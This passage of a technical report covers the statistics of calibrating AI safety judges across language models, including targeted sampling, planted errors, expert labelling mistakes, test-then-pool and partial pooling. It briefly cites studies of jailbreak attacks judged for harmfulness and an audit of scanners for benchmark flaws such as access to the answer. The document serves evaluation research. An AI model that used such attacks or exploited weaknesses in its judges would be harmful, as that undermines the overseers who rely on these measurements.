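One remedy is to sample more heavily where failures are likely, such as among outputs that the first judge passed but a second judge flags. Suppose the second judge catches 60% of the first judge's misses on both A and B and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable outputs it reads. In theory, with the labels divided optimally between the two groups, detecting the sensitivity gap then takes about 930 labels per model instead of 1,650. But in about half of such studies, the experts would find none of A's misses among the outputs that both judges passed, and the estimate of A's sensitivity would be too high.

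This kind of sampling also gives a few labels a lot of influence. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked a safety judge on twelve models and drew 40% of the sample from responses on which two judges disagreed. Two of the paper's authors labelled every response. After weighting, the judge's accuracy met the audit's threshold of 0.75 on every model. For each of two models, changing only the label with the largest weight would have pushed the accuracy below 0.75.

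*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected far more failures by sending experts only the outputs that one judge had flagged. The researchers skipped the rest because nearly all are harmless and labelling them would have used up the budget. The study covers five ways of attacking four language models with harmful requests, and its human labellers found 1,437 harmful responses among 6,642. (The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful ones.)

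With about 360 failures per model on average, a test could detect a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to about 0.83. But the sample includes only failures that the first judge caught. It can show whether four other judges recognise those failures equally well for each model, but not how any judge performs on the failures the first one missed. Those are probably harder to spot, and they could be the only failures on which sensitivity differs between models.

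### Planting known failures

Evaluators can also deliberately add errors to good outputs, so experts don't have to search for failures. Thirty-eight of these altered outputs per model are enough to detect a judge that catches 90% of one model's failures and 60% of another's.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct runs by AI agents that work with electronic health records and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a record from the wrong patient, a tenfold change in a dose or a skipped laboratory check. If 2% of runs failed naturally, finding 416 failures would take about 20,800 labels on randomly chosen runs.

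Six AI judges read each faulty run and its correct original separately. The study measured how much more often they flagged the faulty one, so a judge couldn't score well by flagging everything. This mattered because judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. They couldn't recognise errors that left the answer unchanged. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request, to check that judges weren't reacting to the editing itself.

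To compare models, an evaluator would plant the same mix of errors in each model's good outputs, but there may be too few suitable outputs. In Ghafouri's data, 32 of the 34 correct runs that contained a medication order came from scripts because the agents themselves produced too few suitable runs. Planting dose errors in scripted runs can't show whether a judge is equally likely to catch two models' dose errors.

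Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI reviewers on contradictions that a language model inserted into scientific papers, and suggests that unnatural wording might give some of these errors away. Every system tested did worse on real mistakes.

Errors that look natural can still be unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 AI-generated programs for students' work and rated the AI's errors as more plausible than real ones. But faulty conditions and faulty boundaries made up 68% of the AI's mistakes, while 28% of the students' mistakes fit none of the named categories.

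Planted errors can make a judge look better or worse than it is, depending on the errors chosen. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, had almost no natural conceptual errors in solutions with correct final answers, so it planted 60, for example by misstating a rule. Four AI judges recognised at most about a third of them as errors.

When planted errors are used to compare models, the errors for one model may be faulty. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a length limit silently cut off the outputs of one of the models that generated the examples. This created a false effect, which looked more convincing after larger samples, replication and two further checks. Someone has to read the planted outputs from each model, because a broken output can look like a short one.

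Even a clean set of planted errors is a narrower test than a random sample. It can show that a judge misses more errors when they appear in B's prose, but not whether B's own errors are of a kind the judge tends to miss.

### Pooling types of failure

If each type of failure is too rare to test separately, an evaluator can combine them. With four types at 0.5% each, 500 random labels would include about 2.5 failures of each type, or ten in total.

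The judge's pooled sensitivity depends on the mix of failure types each model produces. Suppose the judge catches 95% of wrong doses and 45% of invented laboratory values, whichever model wrote them. If 90% of A's failures and 30% of B's are wrong doses, and the rest are invented laboratory values, the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on A and 0.60 on B. With enough failures, a pooled test would correctly reject using one calibration for both models' combined failure rates, even though the judge's sensitivity to each type of failure is the same for both models.

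The pooled sensitivities can also match when the sensitivities for each failure type differ, for example if the judge misses more of B's wrong doses but fewer of B's invented values. A single calibration would then be fine for the combined failure rate but wrong for the rate of each type.

Sensitivity does vary this much between types of failure, as GPT-5.4's did between flaws in Mohl and colleagues' audit. Ghafouri's judges found incorrectly reported clinical values the hardest errors to detect. Evaluators who pool should therefore list how many failures of each type the experts found for each model. Even with few failures, a large difference between models in the mix of types is a reason to suspect that the pooled sensitivities differ.

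## Can the experts' own mistakes make the judge look unequal?

If experts wrongly label 1% of acceptable outputs as failures, a judge with the same error rates on two models can look twice as sensitive on one as on the other. Correction methods such as Lee and colleagues' treat the expert labels as true, so they count the experts' mistakes as the judge's.

### One wrong label in a hundred

For example, model A might fail 2% of the time and model G 0.5%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 on both. The experts recognise every real failure but also label 1% of non-failures as failures, and their mistakes are independent of the judge's.

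Among A's 10,000 outputs, the judge misses 20 failures. If the experts read all 9,624 unflagged outputs, they would report about 116 failures, but 96 of those would be correct outputs they had mislabeled. They would also confirm about 182 failures among the flagged outputs, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 182 out of 298, or 61%. For G, the experts would report about 47 failures among the flagged outputs and 102 among the unflagged ones, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 31%.

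In general, let e be the share of true failures that the experts recognise and a the share of non-failures that they wrongly call failures. The share of expert-called failures that are real is

q = θe / [θe + (1 − θ)a]

The judge flags the real ones at its sensitivity and the others at its false-alarm rate, so

apparent Se = q·Se + (1 − q)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + q·J

The judge's error rates are the same in every row of this table:

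| True failure rate | Rate according to experts | Expert-called failures that are real | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 92% | 83% | 98% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 67% | 61% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% | 46% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 33% | 31% | 98% |

With more labels, the experts' mistakes are more likely to make the judge look unequal. With about 2,000 random labels on each of A and G, a test of equal sensitivity would wrongly reject equality nearly 80% of the time. To keep the judge's apparent sensitivity on A within two percentage points of the truth, the experts could wrongly fail only about one in 2,100 acceptable outputs.

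Per-model calibration can still get the difference between models nearly right when the experts make mistakes. It reproduces the experts' own failure rates, 2.98% for A and 1.5% for G. Both are about a point too high, so the difference is 1.49 points against a true 1.5. The ratio is badly off, because A fails four times as often as G but appears to fail only twice as often. Applying A's apparent judge error rates to G would put G at 0.75% and widen the difference to 2.2 points, even though the judge errs equally on both.

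### Telling expert error from judge error

One sign of expert mistakes is that the judge's apparent sensitivity falls as the failure rate falls, while its apparent specificity stays about the same. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports the same effect in medicine, where the gap between true and apparent sensitivity shrinks as a disease becomes more common.

The experts' labels on responses the judge didn't flag give a more direct clue. Failures the judge misses become rarer as a model becomes safer, but the experts' labeling mistakes do not. The true false omission rate is 0.21% for A and 0.05% for G, but the experts' labels would give 1.2% and 1.05%. If the measured rate stays near the same value however safe the model is, it probably reflects the experts' mistakes rather than the judge's.

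Neither clue is proof, because a safer model's remaining failures may be subtler, in which case the judge really would miss more of them. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to re-read the outputs that experts called failures but the judge didn't flag.

If experts err at the same rates on two models that fail equally often, their mistakes can't create a gap in the judge's measured sensitivity, because the share of expert-labeled failures that are real is the same for both models. But the mistakes do shrink a real gap. If the judge's true sensitivity were 90% on A and 60% on B, it would appear as 61% and 41%.

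When experts miss failures, the judge's specificity looks lower than it is. If m is the share of expert-called non-failures that are really failures, the apparent specificity is Sp − m·J. For example, if experts caught only half of the failures and never labelled a non-failure as a failure, a true specificity of 98% would appear as 97.1% on A and 93.4% on a model that fails 10% of the time. This false gap grows with the failure rate, so it matters less when every model fails rarely.

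Both formulas assume that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* simulates a classifier with 80% recall (sensitivity) and 80% specificity, checked against a reference with 90% for each. When 10% of cases are positive, the classifier's apparent recall is 50% if the mistakes are unrelated, but 94% if the classifier also makes every mistake in the reference. So a judge that is fooled by the same smooth prose as the experts will look more accurate than it is, especially on a model that writes more of that prose.

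A judge can also be more accurate than its reference. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* includes a scenario where the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the reference has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, and the disease rate is 30%. By the formula, the test would appear to have a sensitivity of 53%.

### When experts treat the models differently

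Suppose two models both fail 2% of the time and the judge errs equally on them. One expert labels all of the first model's sample and wrongly marks 0.5% of its acceptable outputs as failures. A stricter expert labels all of the second model's sample and wrongly marks 1.5%. The judge's apparent sensitivity is then 73% on the first model and 53% on the second, and the models appear to fail 2.5% and 3.5% of the time. Calibrating the judge cannot remove that one-point difference, because it comes from the experts' labels.

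If each expert instead labels a random half of both samples, both models face the same average strictness. The judge's apparent sensitivity is then 61% for both, which is still wrong but doesn't make the judge look unequal. A single expert can also make the judge look unequal by knowing which model wrote each output and being harder on a competitor's model or one with a bad reputation. Evaluators should therefore remove model names and obvious signatures from the outputs and mix the models in every expert's queue. Some experts may still recognise a model by its style.

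Some researchers estimate how severe each rater is instead of only balancing severity across models. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the many-facet Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments, with separate terms for the rater's severity, the comment and the survey question. The raters' work must overlap, because if each expert labels only one model, the expert's severity can't be separated from the model's effect. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a rater may not be equally severe towards everyone, and that severity may depend on the order in which the rater sees the cases, though both possibilities are usually assumed away. An expert who is harsh on only one model is an example of the first problem. Putting the outputs in random order protects against the second, because fatigue then affects all models alike.

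### When experts see the judge's verdict

UCSF's checklist for diagnostic studies includes whether the people measuring the outcome were blinded to the result of the test under evaluation. Here, that means hiding the judge's verdict from the experts. If experts were otherwise perfect but accepted the verdict on one output in five, the judge's apparent sensitivity would be 93% on A and 71% on B. Both figures are too high, and the gap between them is 22 points instead of the true 30.

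The best evidence of such copying comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each of the 200 quotes. Only some of the workers saw tags suggested by an AI model.

When the five experts worked without GPT-4's suggestions, 40% of the majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's. With the suggestions, 81% to 87% did. GPT-4's average F1 score against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags hadn't changed. The share of cases where all five agreed rose from 8% to 38% when they saw the suggested tags highlighted, so high agreement between experts who have seen the same verdict is weak evidence that they are right. The effect was especially large for one rare theme, which the majority found in 4 quotes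 without suggestions and in 19 with them.

These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and specialists may be harder to sway. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a more objective task, correcting values that an AI had read from emission tables. It found that annotators had only a weak tendency to leave errors in place, and that those who liked AI less corrected more of them. Judging whether a reply is harmful is probably closer to the crowdworkers' task.

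Mohl and colleagues' graders could see the scanners' output when they graded the test transcripts, but not when they graded 770 development transcripts. If they had copied the output heavily, measured sensitivity should have been higher on the test set. GPT-5.4's sensitivity was higher there for three of the four flaws (70% versus 53% for access to the answer), but Claude Sonnet 4.6's was lower for all four. This comparison is rough, because the two sets contained different benchmarks and the team had tuned the scanners on the development set.

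The team had a reason to show the scanners' output, since reviewers found some flaws difficult or impossible to identify without it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, uses a compromise in which annotators commit to a first judgment before they see the AI's answer, and disagreements go to re-annotation. Measured against the final labels on that disputed subset, the original routine labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes but a recall often around 0.5. The annotators mostly erred by missing attributes, although a subset chosen for disagreement exaggerates how often they did. An evaluator who follows this procedure should also keep the first, blind labels, because only those are independent of the judge.

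### Reading the apparent failures twice

Experts label few of a safe model's outputs as failures, but those few labels cause most of the distortion in the estimates. If experts label 150 flagged and 350 unflagged outputs from A, they will report about four failures among the unflagged ones, of which fewer than one is real on average. Each of the four represents about 27 outputs, so wrongly labeling a single unflagged output as a failure lowers the judge's estimated sensitivity from 100% to 87% when the unflagged sample has no other reported failures.

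A second expert can re-read only the outputs that the first called failures, with a third settling disagreements. For model A, this adds about 81 labels to the original 500. If the experts' mistakes are unrelated, the share of non-failures wrongly labelled as failures falls from 1% to about 0.02%, and the judge's apparent sensitivity rises from 61% to 89% on A and from 31% to 87% on G.

Re-reading also improves precision, which is just as valuable. Telling model A's 2% failure rate from model C's 1% takes about 460 labels per model if the experts are perfect and the labels are split well between flagged and unflagged outputs. If the experts make wrong calls 1% of the time, it takes about 2,280, because their wrong labels among the unflagged outputs add far more variance than the judge's real misses. Re-reading cuts the total to about 570 per model, including the second and third labels.

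The saving depends on the second expert not repeating the first one's mistakes. If half of the wrong calls concern outputs that any expert would misjudge, the apparent sensitivities are 73% and 46%, and comparing A and C takes about 1,500 labels per model. Some of those outputs may have no right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question the usual practice of merging several human ratings into one gold label, because the criteria don't settle the rating of every item (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*). Adding experts doesn't fix an unclear rubric, but marking such outputs as disputed and reporting the judge's error rates with and without them at least shows how much the results depend on them.

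Evaluators shouldn't discard failures that experts disagree on. If each expert recognises 90% of failures, requiring two matching labels keeps 81% of them, while sending disagreements to a third reader keeps 89%.

Re-reading only the apparent failures that the judge passed would take about four second readings instead of 77, but it would bias the results in the judge's favour. It checks only labels that count against the judge, so it can only raise the judge's measured sensitivity. If the second readers miss one real failure in ten, that sensitivity would be 91% on A and 63% on B instead of 90% and 60%. This bias is small next to the 29 points by which single labelling lowers the figure for A. The same problem arises in medicine, where in 1998 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, convened four advisory panels on matters that included how to resolve discrepant results between a new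 test and its reference. Second readers should also not know that they are re-reading, so their queue needs some ordinary outputs mixed in.

### Estimating without a perfect reference

If the experts' error rates are known, algebra can remove their effect. Choi and colleagues give the correction, which translates as follows. With r the share of outputs that experts call failures, x the share that the judge flags and experts call failures, and y the share that the judge flags and experts pass:

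θ = (r − a) / (e − a)

θ·Se = [(1 − a)x − a·y] / (e − a)

Dividing the second by the first gives the sensitivity. For A, r is 2.98%, x is 1.82% and y is 1.94%, so the sensitivity is 90%.

A small error in a, the rate at which experts wrongly fail acceptable outputs, can undo the correction. If a is really 1% but the evaluator assumes 0.8%, the corrected sensitivity is 82% on A and 65% on G, so the false gap returns. If the evaluator assumes 1.2%, G's corrected sensitivity is an impossible 149%. Estimating a from 500 non-failures whose status a panel has settled leaves a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, and even 2,000 leave 0.22. Choi and colleagues note that enlarging the main audit can't reduce this part of the uncertainty, and that a single fallible label per output, with unknown error rates, generally doesn't determine the true rate.

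Repeated labels can be used to estimate the experts' own error rates. Walter and Irwig (1988) count the unknowns in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. With R fallible raters there are two error rates for each, plus the true rate, or 2R + 1. The raters' yes/no answers form 2^R patterns, whose frequencies give 2^R − 1 independent numbers. One rater gives one number for three unknowns, two give three for five, and three give seven for seven, so at least three raters are needed without further assumptions. A fourth leaves six numbers spare for checking whether the model fits. These are called latent class models because the true class is hidden, and Collins and Huynh review their use in medicine.

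In Walter and Irwig's example, three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three saw thickening of the lung lining in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. The fitted model estimates that 5.4% of the men had thickening, and that the readers' false-positive rates were 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0% and their miss rates 24%, 36% and 25%. Treating the majority opinion as the truth would have given miss rates of only 15%, 25% and 16%. Assuming that experts make wrong calls 1% of the time is therefore not too harsh.

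The judge and two experts make three raters, so an evaluator can fit the statistical model separately to each AI model's outputs and compare the judge's sensitivities, but this takes many expert labels. In the X-ray study, the miss rates were estimated from roughly 91 affected men and have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Finding 91 failures from A would take about 4,600 random outputs, each read by two experts.

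Assuming that some error rates are the same across models reduces the number of unknowns. One version needs only the judge and one expert, provided that the two models have different failure rates and that each rater has the same error rates on both models. The labels then give six numbers to estimate six unknowns, but this version assumes the equality that the evaluator wants to test. A more useful version uses two experts and assumes only that each expert's error rates are the same for both models, which blinding and mixed queues make plausible. The judge's error rates can then differ between models, and the labels give 14 numbers to estimate 10 unknowns.

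All of these models assume that, among outputs with the same true status, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If experts and judges tend to get the same difficult outputs wrong, this assumption fails and the model counts their shared errors as correct. With exactly three raters, this failure can't be detected from the data. Walter and Irwig note that the second of their three readers looks less accurate than the other two, but the same counts could arise if the first and third make the same mistakes.

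## What may be concluded when a test finds no difference?

Little can be concluded from a test that finds no difference unless it had enough labels to detect a harmful one. Suppose experts label 500 random outputs from each of models A and E, and the judge's specificity is estimated at 98% on both. The 95% interval for the gap in specificity still runs from about −1.8 to +1.8 points. A gap of 1.8 points would shift a shared-calibration estimate by about 2 points, as much as either model's failure rate. The sample is therefore compatible with the judge erring equally on both models, but also with a difference that would double E's estimated failure rate or reduce it to zero.

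### Testing first and sharing afterwards

One procedure is to test whether the judge's error rates are equal across models, share one calibration if the test doesn't reject, and calibrate each model separately if it does. Clinical statisticians call this test-then-pool and use it to decide whether to add control patients from an earlier trial to those of a new one. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes it as merging the two control groups if they are similar enough in a preliminary test, and otherwise discarding the earlier data.

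The table gives approximate results for the procedure on models A and E, with 500 random labels and 10,000 judged outputs per model. Both models fail 2% of the time, so the true difference in failure rates is zero. The judge's specificity on A is 98%. The evaluator tests for equal specificity at the 5% level, then calculates a 95% interval for the difference in failure rates.

| Judge's specificity on E | Chance that the test leads to sharing | Error in E's failure rate if shared | 95% intervals that contain the true difference |
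|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 0 | 92% |
| 97.5% | 92% | 0.6 points | 60% |
| 97% | 83% | 1.1 points | 20% |
| 96% | 55% | 2.2 points | 43% |
| 95% | 27% | 3.3 points | 70% |

The procedure does worst when the gap is about one point, which is too small for the test to detect reliably but large enough to make the comparison misleading. The estimate is then 1.1 points too high, and the shared interval extends only about 0.6 points either side of it. Labelling flagged outputs instead of random ones would usually reveal a one-point gap. But a gap of 0.3 points, which moves the estimate by a third of a point, would go undetected about 70% of the time even if experts labelled every flagged output.

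Low power is only part of the problem, because coverage is below 95% even in the first row, where the judge errs equally on both models. The test rejects in that row only when the sample exaggerates the gap between the judge's error rates, and the separate calibrations then use the same exaggerated figures. *Error-Controlled Borrowing* cites a similar 2020 finding by Li and colleagues that test-then-pool can produce too many false positives in clinical trials even when the two control groups match perfectly. *Two sources of poor coverage of confidence intervals after model selection* (2017) distinguishes two causes. The preliminary test sometimes chooses the wrong statistical model, and the later analysis reuses the same data without allowing for the choice.

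Kabaila and Kuveke (2017), in *The large sample coverage probability of confidence intervals in general regression models*, calculate how unreliable a confidence interval can be when terms are dropped after a non-significant test. Their example is a textbook analysis of oral contraceptives and heart attacks, in which two interaction terms were dropped because a test found no significant evidence that they differed from zero. The resulting 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.97 to 5.48, while keeping both interactions gives an interval from 1.15 to 11.1. If the true interactions had the least favourable values, testing them first and dropping them if they aren't significant would produce an interval that contains the true odds ratio only 33% of the time. For an AI judge, dropping the interactions corresponds to assuming that its error rates are the same for every model it evaluates.

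Raising the significance level of the preliminary test makes sharing rarer. At a 50% level, about two thirds of the intervals in the 97% row would contain the true difference, instead of a fifth. *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the coverage probability* (2015) reports a similar improvement for a test that economists use to choose between two regression models. But at every level studied there, the interval computed after the test was wider on average than an interval from the more general model adjusted to the same minimum coverage. If the same holds here, an evaluator who wants a trustworthy interval would do better to skip the test and calibrate each model separately.

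### Three positions on sharing

Lee and colleagues justify sharing by assuming that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is truly a failure. They base this assumption on the common practice of using the same judge and prompt for the labelled and evaluated sets. Sharing suits evaluators who collect expert labels once while new outputs keep arriving.

They concede that the assumption can fail, and suggest grouping outputs by a factor that affects the judge, such as length, then correcting each group separately and combining the results. If the judge misses more of B's failures only because of their length, both models could correctly share one calibration within each length group. The evaluator would have to know that length is the reason, and would need enough labelled failures in each group. Grouping by model instead means calibrating the judge separately for each model.

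Fiedler argues that an evaluator must justify using a shared calibration. He considers an interval for ΔJ that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for this. He recommends estimating the judge's error rates on every model before sharing a calibration. Once those rates have proved stable for a particular judge and set of models, he accepts sharing in later evaluations.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the question because it needs labels from each model anyway. Its tuned form, PPI++, estimates a model's failure rate as

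θ = failure rate among labelled outputs + λ × (flag rate in the full run − flag rate among labelled outputs)

If the labelled sample happens to contain too few flagged outputs, the second term raises the estimate to compensate. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen independently of the labels. This holds whatever the judge's sensitivity and specificity, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample of the model's own outputs.

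Fiedler also considers using A's labels in this formula to estimate B's failure rate, so that the two flag rates come from different models. Each extra point of true failure adds J points to the flag rate, so the estimate is correct only if λ = 1/J. With that value, the formula becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates. For B it gives 0.02 + (0.0316 − 0.0376)/0.88 = 1.3%, the same wrong answer as before.

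When A has its own labels, the best λ in a large run is θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)], which is 0.48 here, while 1/J is 1.14. As the judge gets weaker, the best λ shrinks towards zero but 1/J grows without limit.

### Fiedler's comparison of the methods

Fiedler tested these methods on the exam questions described earlier from the MMLU-Pro benchmark: 1,290 in mathematics, 717 in biology, 1,101 in law and 963 in engineering. The two small models were again Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Fiedler used a random third of the questions in each subject for calibration and the rest for testing.

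The shared calibration used labels on Qwen's answers only (about 430 in mathematics), as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one with no labels. PPI++ used the same total, split equally between the two models. Fiedler also ran PPI++ and a per-model Rogan–Gladen correction with twice as many labels, so that every calibration question had a label for both models.

The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, so a positive figure means Gemma fails less often. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval does not contain the true difference.

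| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared calibration | PPI++, same labels | Per-model Rogan–Gladen, twice the labels | PPI++, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral | +0.3 | −4.6* | −8.9* | −0.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8* | −5.7* | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral | +4.8 | −12.7* | −33.0* | +14.9* | −0.2 | +14.2* |
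| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5* | −21.8* | +13.7 | −6.6 | +13.3* |
| Law, Mistral | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0* | −8.1* | +1.0 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Engineering, Mistral | +1.2 | +9.3* | +20.8* | +4.4 | −7.3 | +4.7 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 | +2.3 | +5.4 |

In all eight comparisons, shared calibration gave an estimate further from the true difference than the uncorrected verdicts did, because it divides the raw difference by J. In biology, both methods ranked the worse model higher, and their intervals excluded zero.

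The results also show that a non-significant ΔJ is weak evidence that the judge errs equally on both models. The 95% interval for ΔJ included zero in six of the eight comparisons, and in four of those six the shared-calibration interval missed the true difference. Testing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed unequal errors in two of the four, both with Mistral as the judge. Specificity (the share of correct answers left unflagged) differed clearly between the models in mathematics, and sensitivity (the share of wrong answers caught) differed clearly in engineering. In the other two, with Gemma 4 as the judge in mathematics and law, the intervals for both gaps included zero.

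Per-model Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but they were often too wide to be useful. In biology, with Mistral as the judge, they ran from about −64 to +53 points. In mathematics, with the same judge and number of labels, the interval was 26 points wide, compared with 8 for PPI++.

Three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology missed the true value. Fiedler treats this as a sign that no estimator is reliable with such a poor judge, but the sample of questions may also be a cause. Mistral's J on Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, so the best λ was below 0.1 and PPI++ mostly reproduced Gemma's accuracy on the labelled questions. Its estimate was 81%, while Gemma's accuracy on the test questions was 77%. The estimate with the other judge was nearly the same, which suggests that the labelled third happened to be easier for Gemma. Doubling the labels used more of that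 third, so it narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

These results come from weak judges and frequent failures, as noted earlier, and from a single random split of the questions. Choi and colleagues also cite research showing that estimating λ from few labels can add considerable uncertainty, which matters more when the labelled sample contains only a few failures. In the running example, splitting the labels by verdict is a better choice than PPI++ with random labels, and neither method requires the judge to err equally on all models.

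Fiedler's simulations show the same pattern without the complications of real data. The true difference is 5 points, and the judge's J is 0.3 on the first model. The bias of shared calibration grows steadily as the judge's J on the second model rises. When the second J reaches 0.6, shared calibration is more biased and has worse coverage than the raw verdicts, while the PPI++ estimate stays close to the true difference.

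### Showing that the errors are close enough

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the judge's error rates on the models differ by at least a chosen margin, and the evaluator shares one calibration across models only if the test rejects this. With a small sample, an equivalence test therefore usually leads to separate calibrations, whereas a difference test usually leads to a shared one. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes both kinds of test for merging trial data.

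The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure, which *On the two-step hybrid design for augmenting randomized trials using real-world data* (2025) traces to Schuirmann (1987). One test checks that the gap is below the upper margin, and the other checks that it is above the lower margin. If each uses the 5% level, both pass exactly when the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margins. With 500 random labels per model, the interval for the specificity gap between A and E extends about 1.5 points either way, so the procedure cannot pass with a narrower margin than that, even if the observed specificities are equal.

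The margin should come from the comparison the evaluator will report. Suppose the evaluator wants to tell A's 2% failure rate from C's 1% and will accept an error of 0.25 points from sharing. At a 2% failure rate, the error formula allows

- a specificity gap of 0.0025 × 0.88/0.98, or about 0.22 points
- a sensitivity gap of 0.0025 × 0.88/0.02, or 11 points

Each limit assumes that the other rate is exactly equal across models. If both gaps reached their limits in opposite directions, the error would be 0.5 points. For a model that fails 10% of the time, the specificity limit barely changes, but the sensitivity limit falls to about 2 points.

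A conventional margin would be a poor substitute. *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023) describes a margin of 0.25 or 0.30 standard deviations. A yes/no outcome with a 98% rate has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the smaller margin would allow a specificity gap of 3.5 points, and so an error of 3.9 points in the failure rate. For sensitivity, the same margin would be 7.5 points, which is stricter than necessary.

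The margins based on the comparison require many labels. The label counts below give an 80% chance of passing when the judge errs equally on both models.

| What the evaluator shows | Margin | Expert labels per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal specificity, random labels | 0.22 points | 68,000 |
| Equal specificity, every flagged output among 68,000 judged | 0.22 points | 2,600 |
| Equal sensitivity, random labels | 11 points | 6,400 |
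| Equal sensitivity, best split by verdict | 11 points | 6,000 |

Landesberg and Narayan's check covers both gaps at once by comparing the shared estimate with one from the model's own labels. Showing that the two estimates agree to within 0.25 points for A takes about 5,400 labels, even with exact shared calibration and unlimited judged outputs. Comparing A with C without any sharing takes about 510 labels per model.

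Whatever the failure rate, the equivalence check takes roughly nine times as many labels per model as the comparison if the margin is a quarter of the difference between the models. The check needs fewer labels than the comparison only when the margin exceeds about three quarters of the difference, and an error that large could cancel most of it. Equivalence testing is therefore worthwhile mainly when the evaluator will reuse a calibration many times on the same models. A stock of planted errors could also reduce the labeling, because about 130 failures per model are enough for the sensitivity margin.

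Passing the test limits the error but doesn't remove it. *On the two-step hybrid design* reports that merging data after an equivalence test can still produce too many false positives in the final analysis. A simple precaution is to widen the final interval by the margin. For A and C, the interval from shared flag rates would then extend 0.8 points on each side instead of 0.56, which would still usually be narrow enough to detect a one-point difference.

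In *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool*, Yang, Liu and Evans (2026) control the false-positive rate of the final test directly and report higher power than standard test-then-pool methods. They compare whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages. That could help with graded scores but not with yes/no verdicts, because the average of yes/no verdicts determines their whole distribution.

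### Drawing each model's error rates towards a common value

Partial pooling is a compromise between one calibration for all models and a separate one for each. It treats the models' true error rates as scattered around a common value and moves each model's estimate part of the way towards that value. In the standard version, the fraction moved is v/(v + τ²), where v is the variance of the model's own estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across models. As *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) explains, τ = 0 gives full pooling and an infinite τ gives separate estimates. A model with many labels has a small v, so its estimate moves little.

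Moving an estimate a fraction w of the way multiplies its variance by (1 − w)² but adds a squared bias of w²d², where d is the distance between the model's true rate and the common value. The average squared error therefore falls when

d² < v(2 − w)/w

With full pooling (w = 1), this becomes d² < v, the condition that *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives. Pooling helps most when a model's own estimate is noisy and the common value is close to that model's true value.

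Suppose the judge's true sensitivity is 90% on model A and 60% on model B, the common sensitivity is known to be 75%, and experts find ten failures from each model. The separate estimates for A and B have standard errors of 9.5 and 15.5 points. Replacing both estimates with the common value gives an error of 15 points for each, which is worse for A and only slightly better for B. Moving each estimate halfway toward the common value reduces the typical error to 8.9 points for A and 10.8 for B.

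A lower squared error for each model doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. With 500 random labels on each of A and E, full pooling would reduce the squared error of both specificity estimates, because each true value is only half a point from the average of the two. But pooling would bias the two estimates in opposite directions, so the estimated difference in failure rates would be about 1.1 points too large on average, and its narrow interval would usually exclude zero. Separate calibrations would give an unbiased estimate of the difference, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

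Specificity rarely needs to be pooled across models if the evaluator uses the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs to label. With 150 labels on A's flagged outputs, the standard error of A's specificity is below 0.2 points, so if A differs from the common value by even half a point, pooling adds more error than it removes. Pooling is more useful for sensitivity, because each model's unflagged sample contains so few misses.

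If an evaluator labels 150 flagged and 350 unflagged outputs from each of ten models that resemble A, the missed failures add about 0.23 points to the standard error of each model's failure rate. Using one shared sensitivity estimate for all ten lowers this to about 0.07 points. For a model whose true sensitivity is within about ten points of the common value, this reduction outweighs the bias that sharing introduces.

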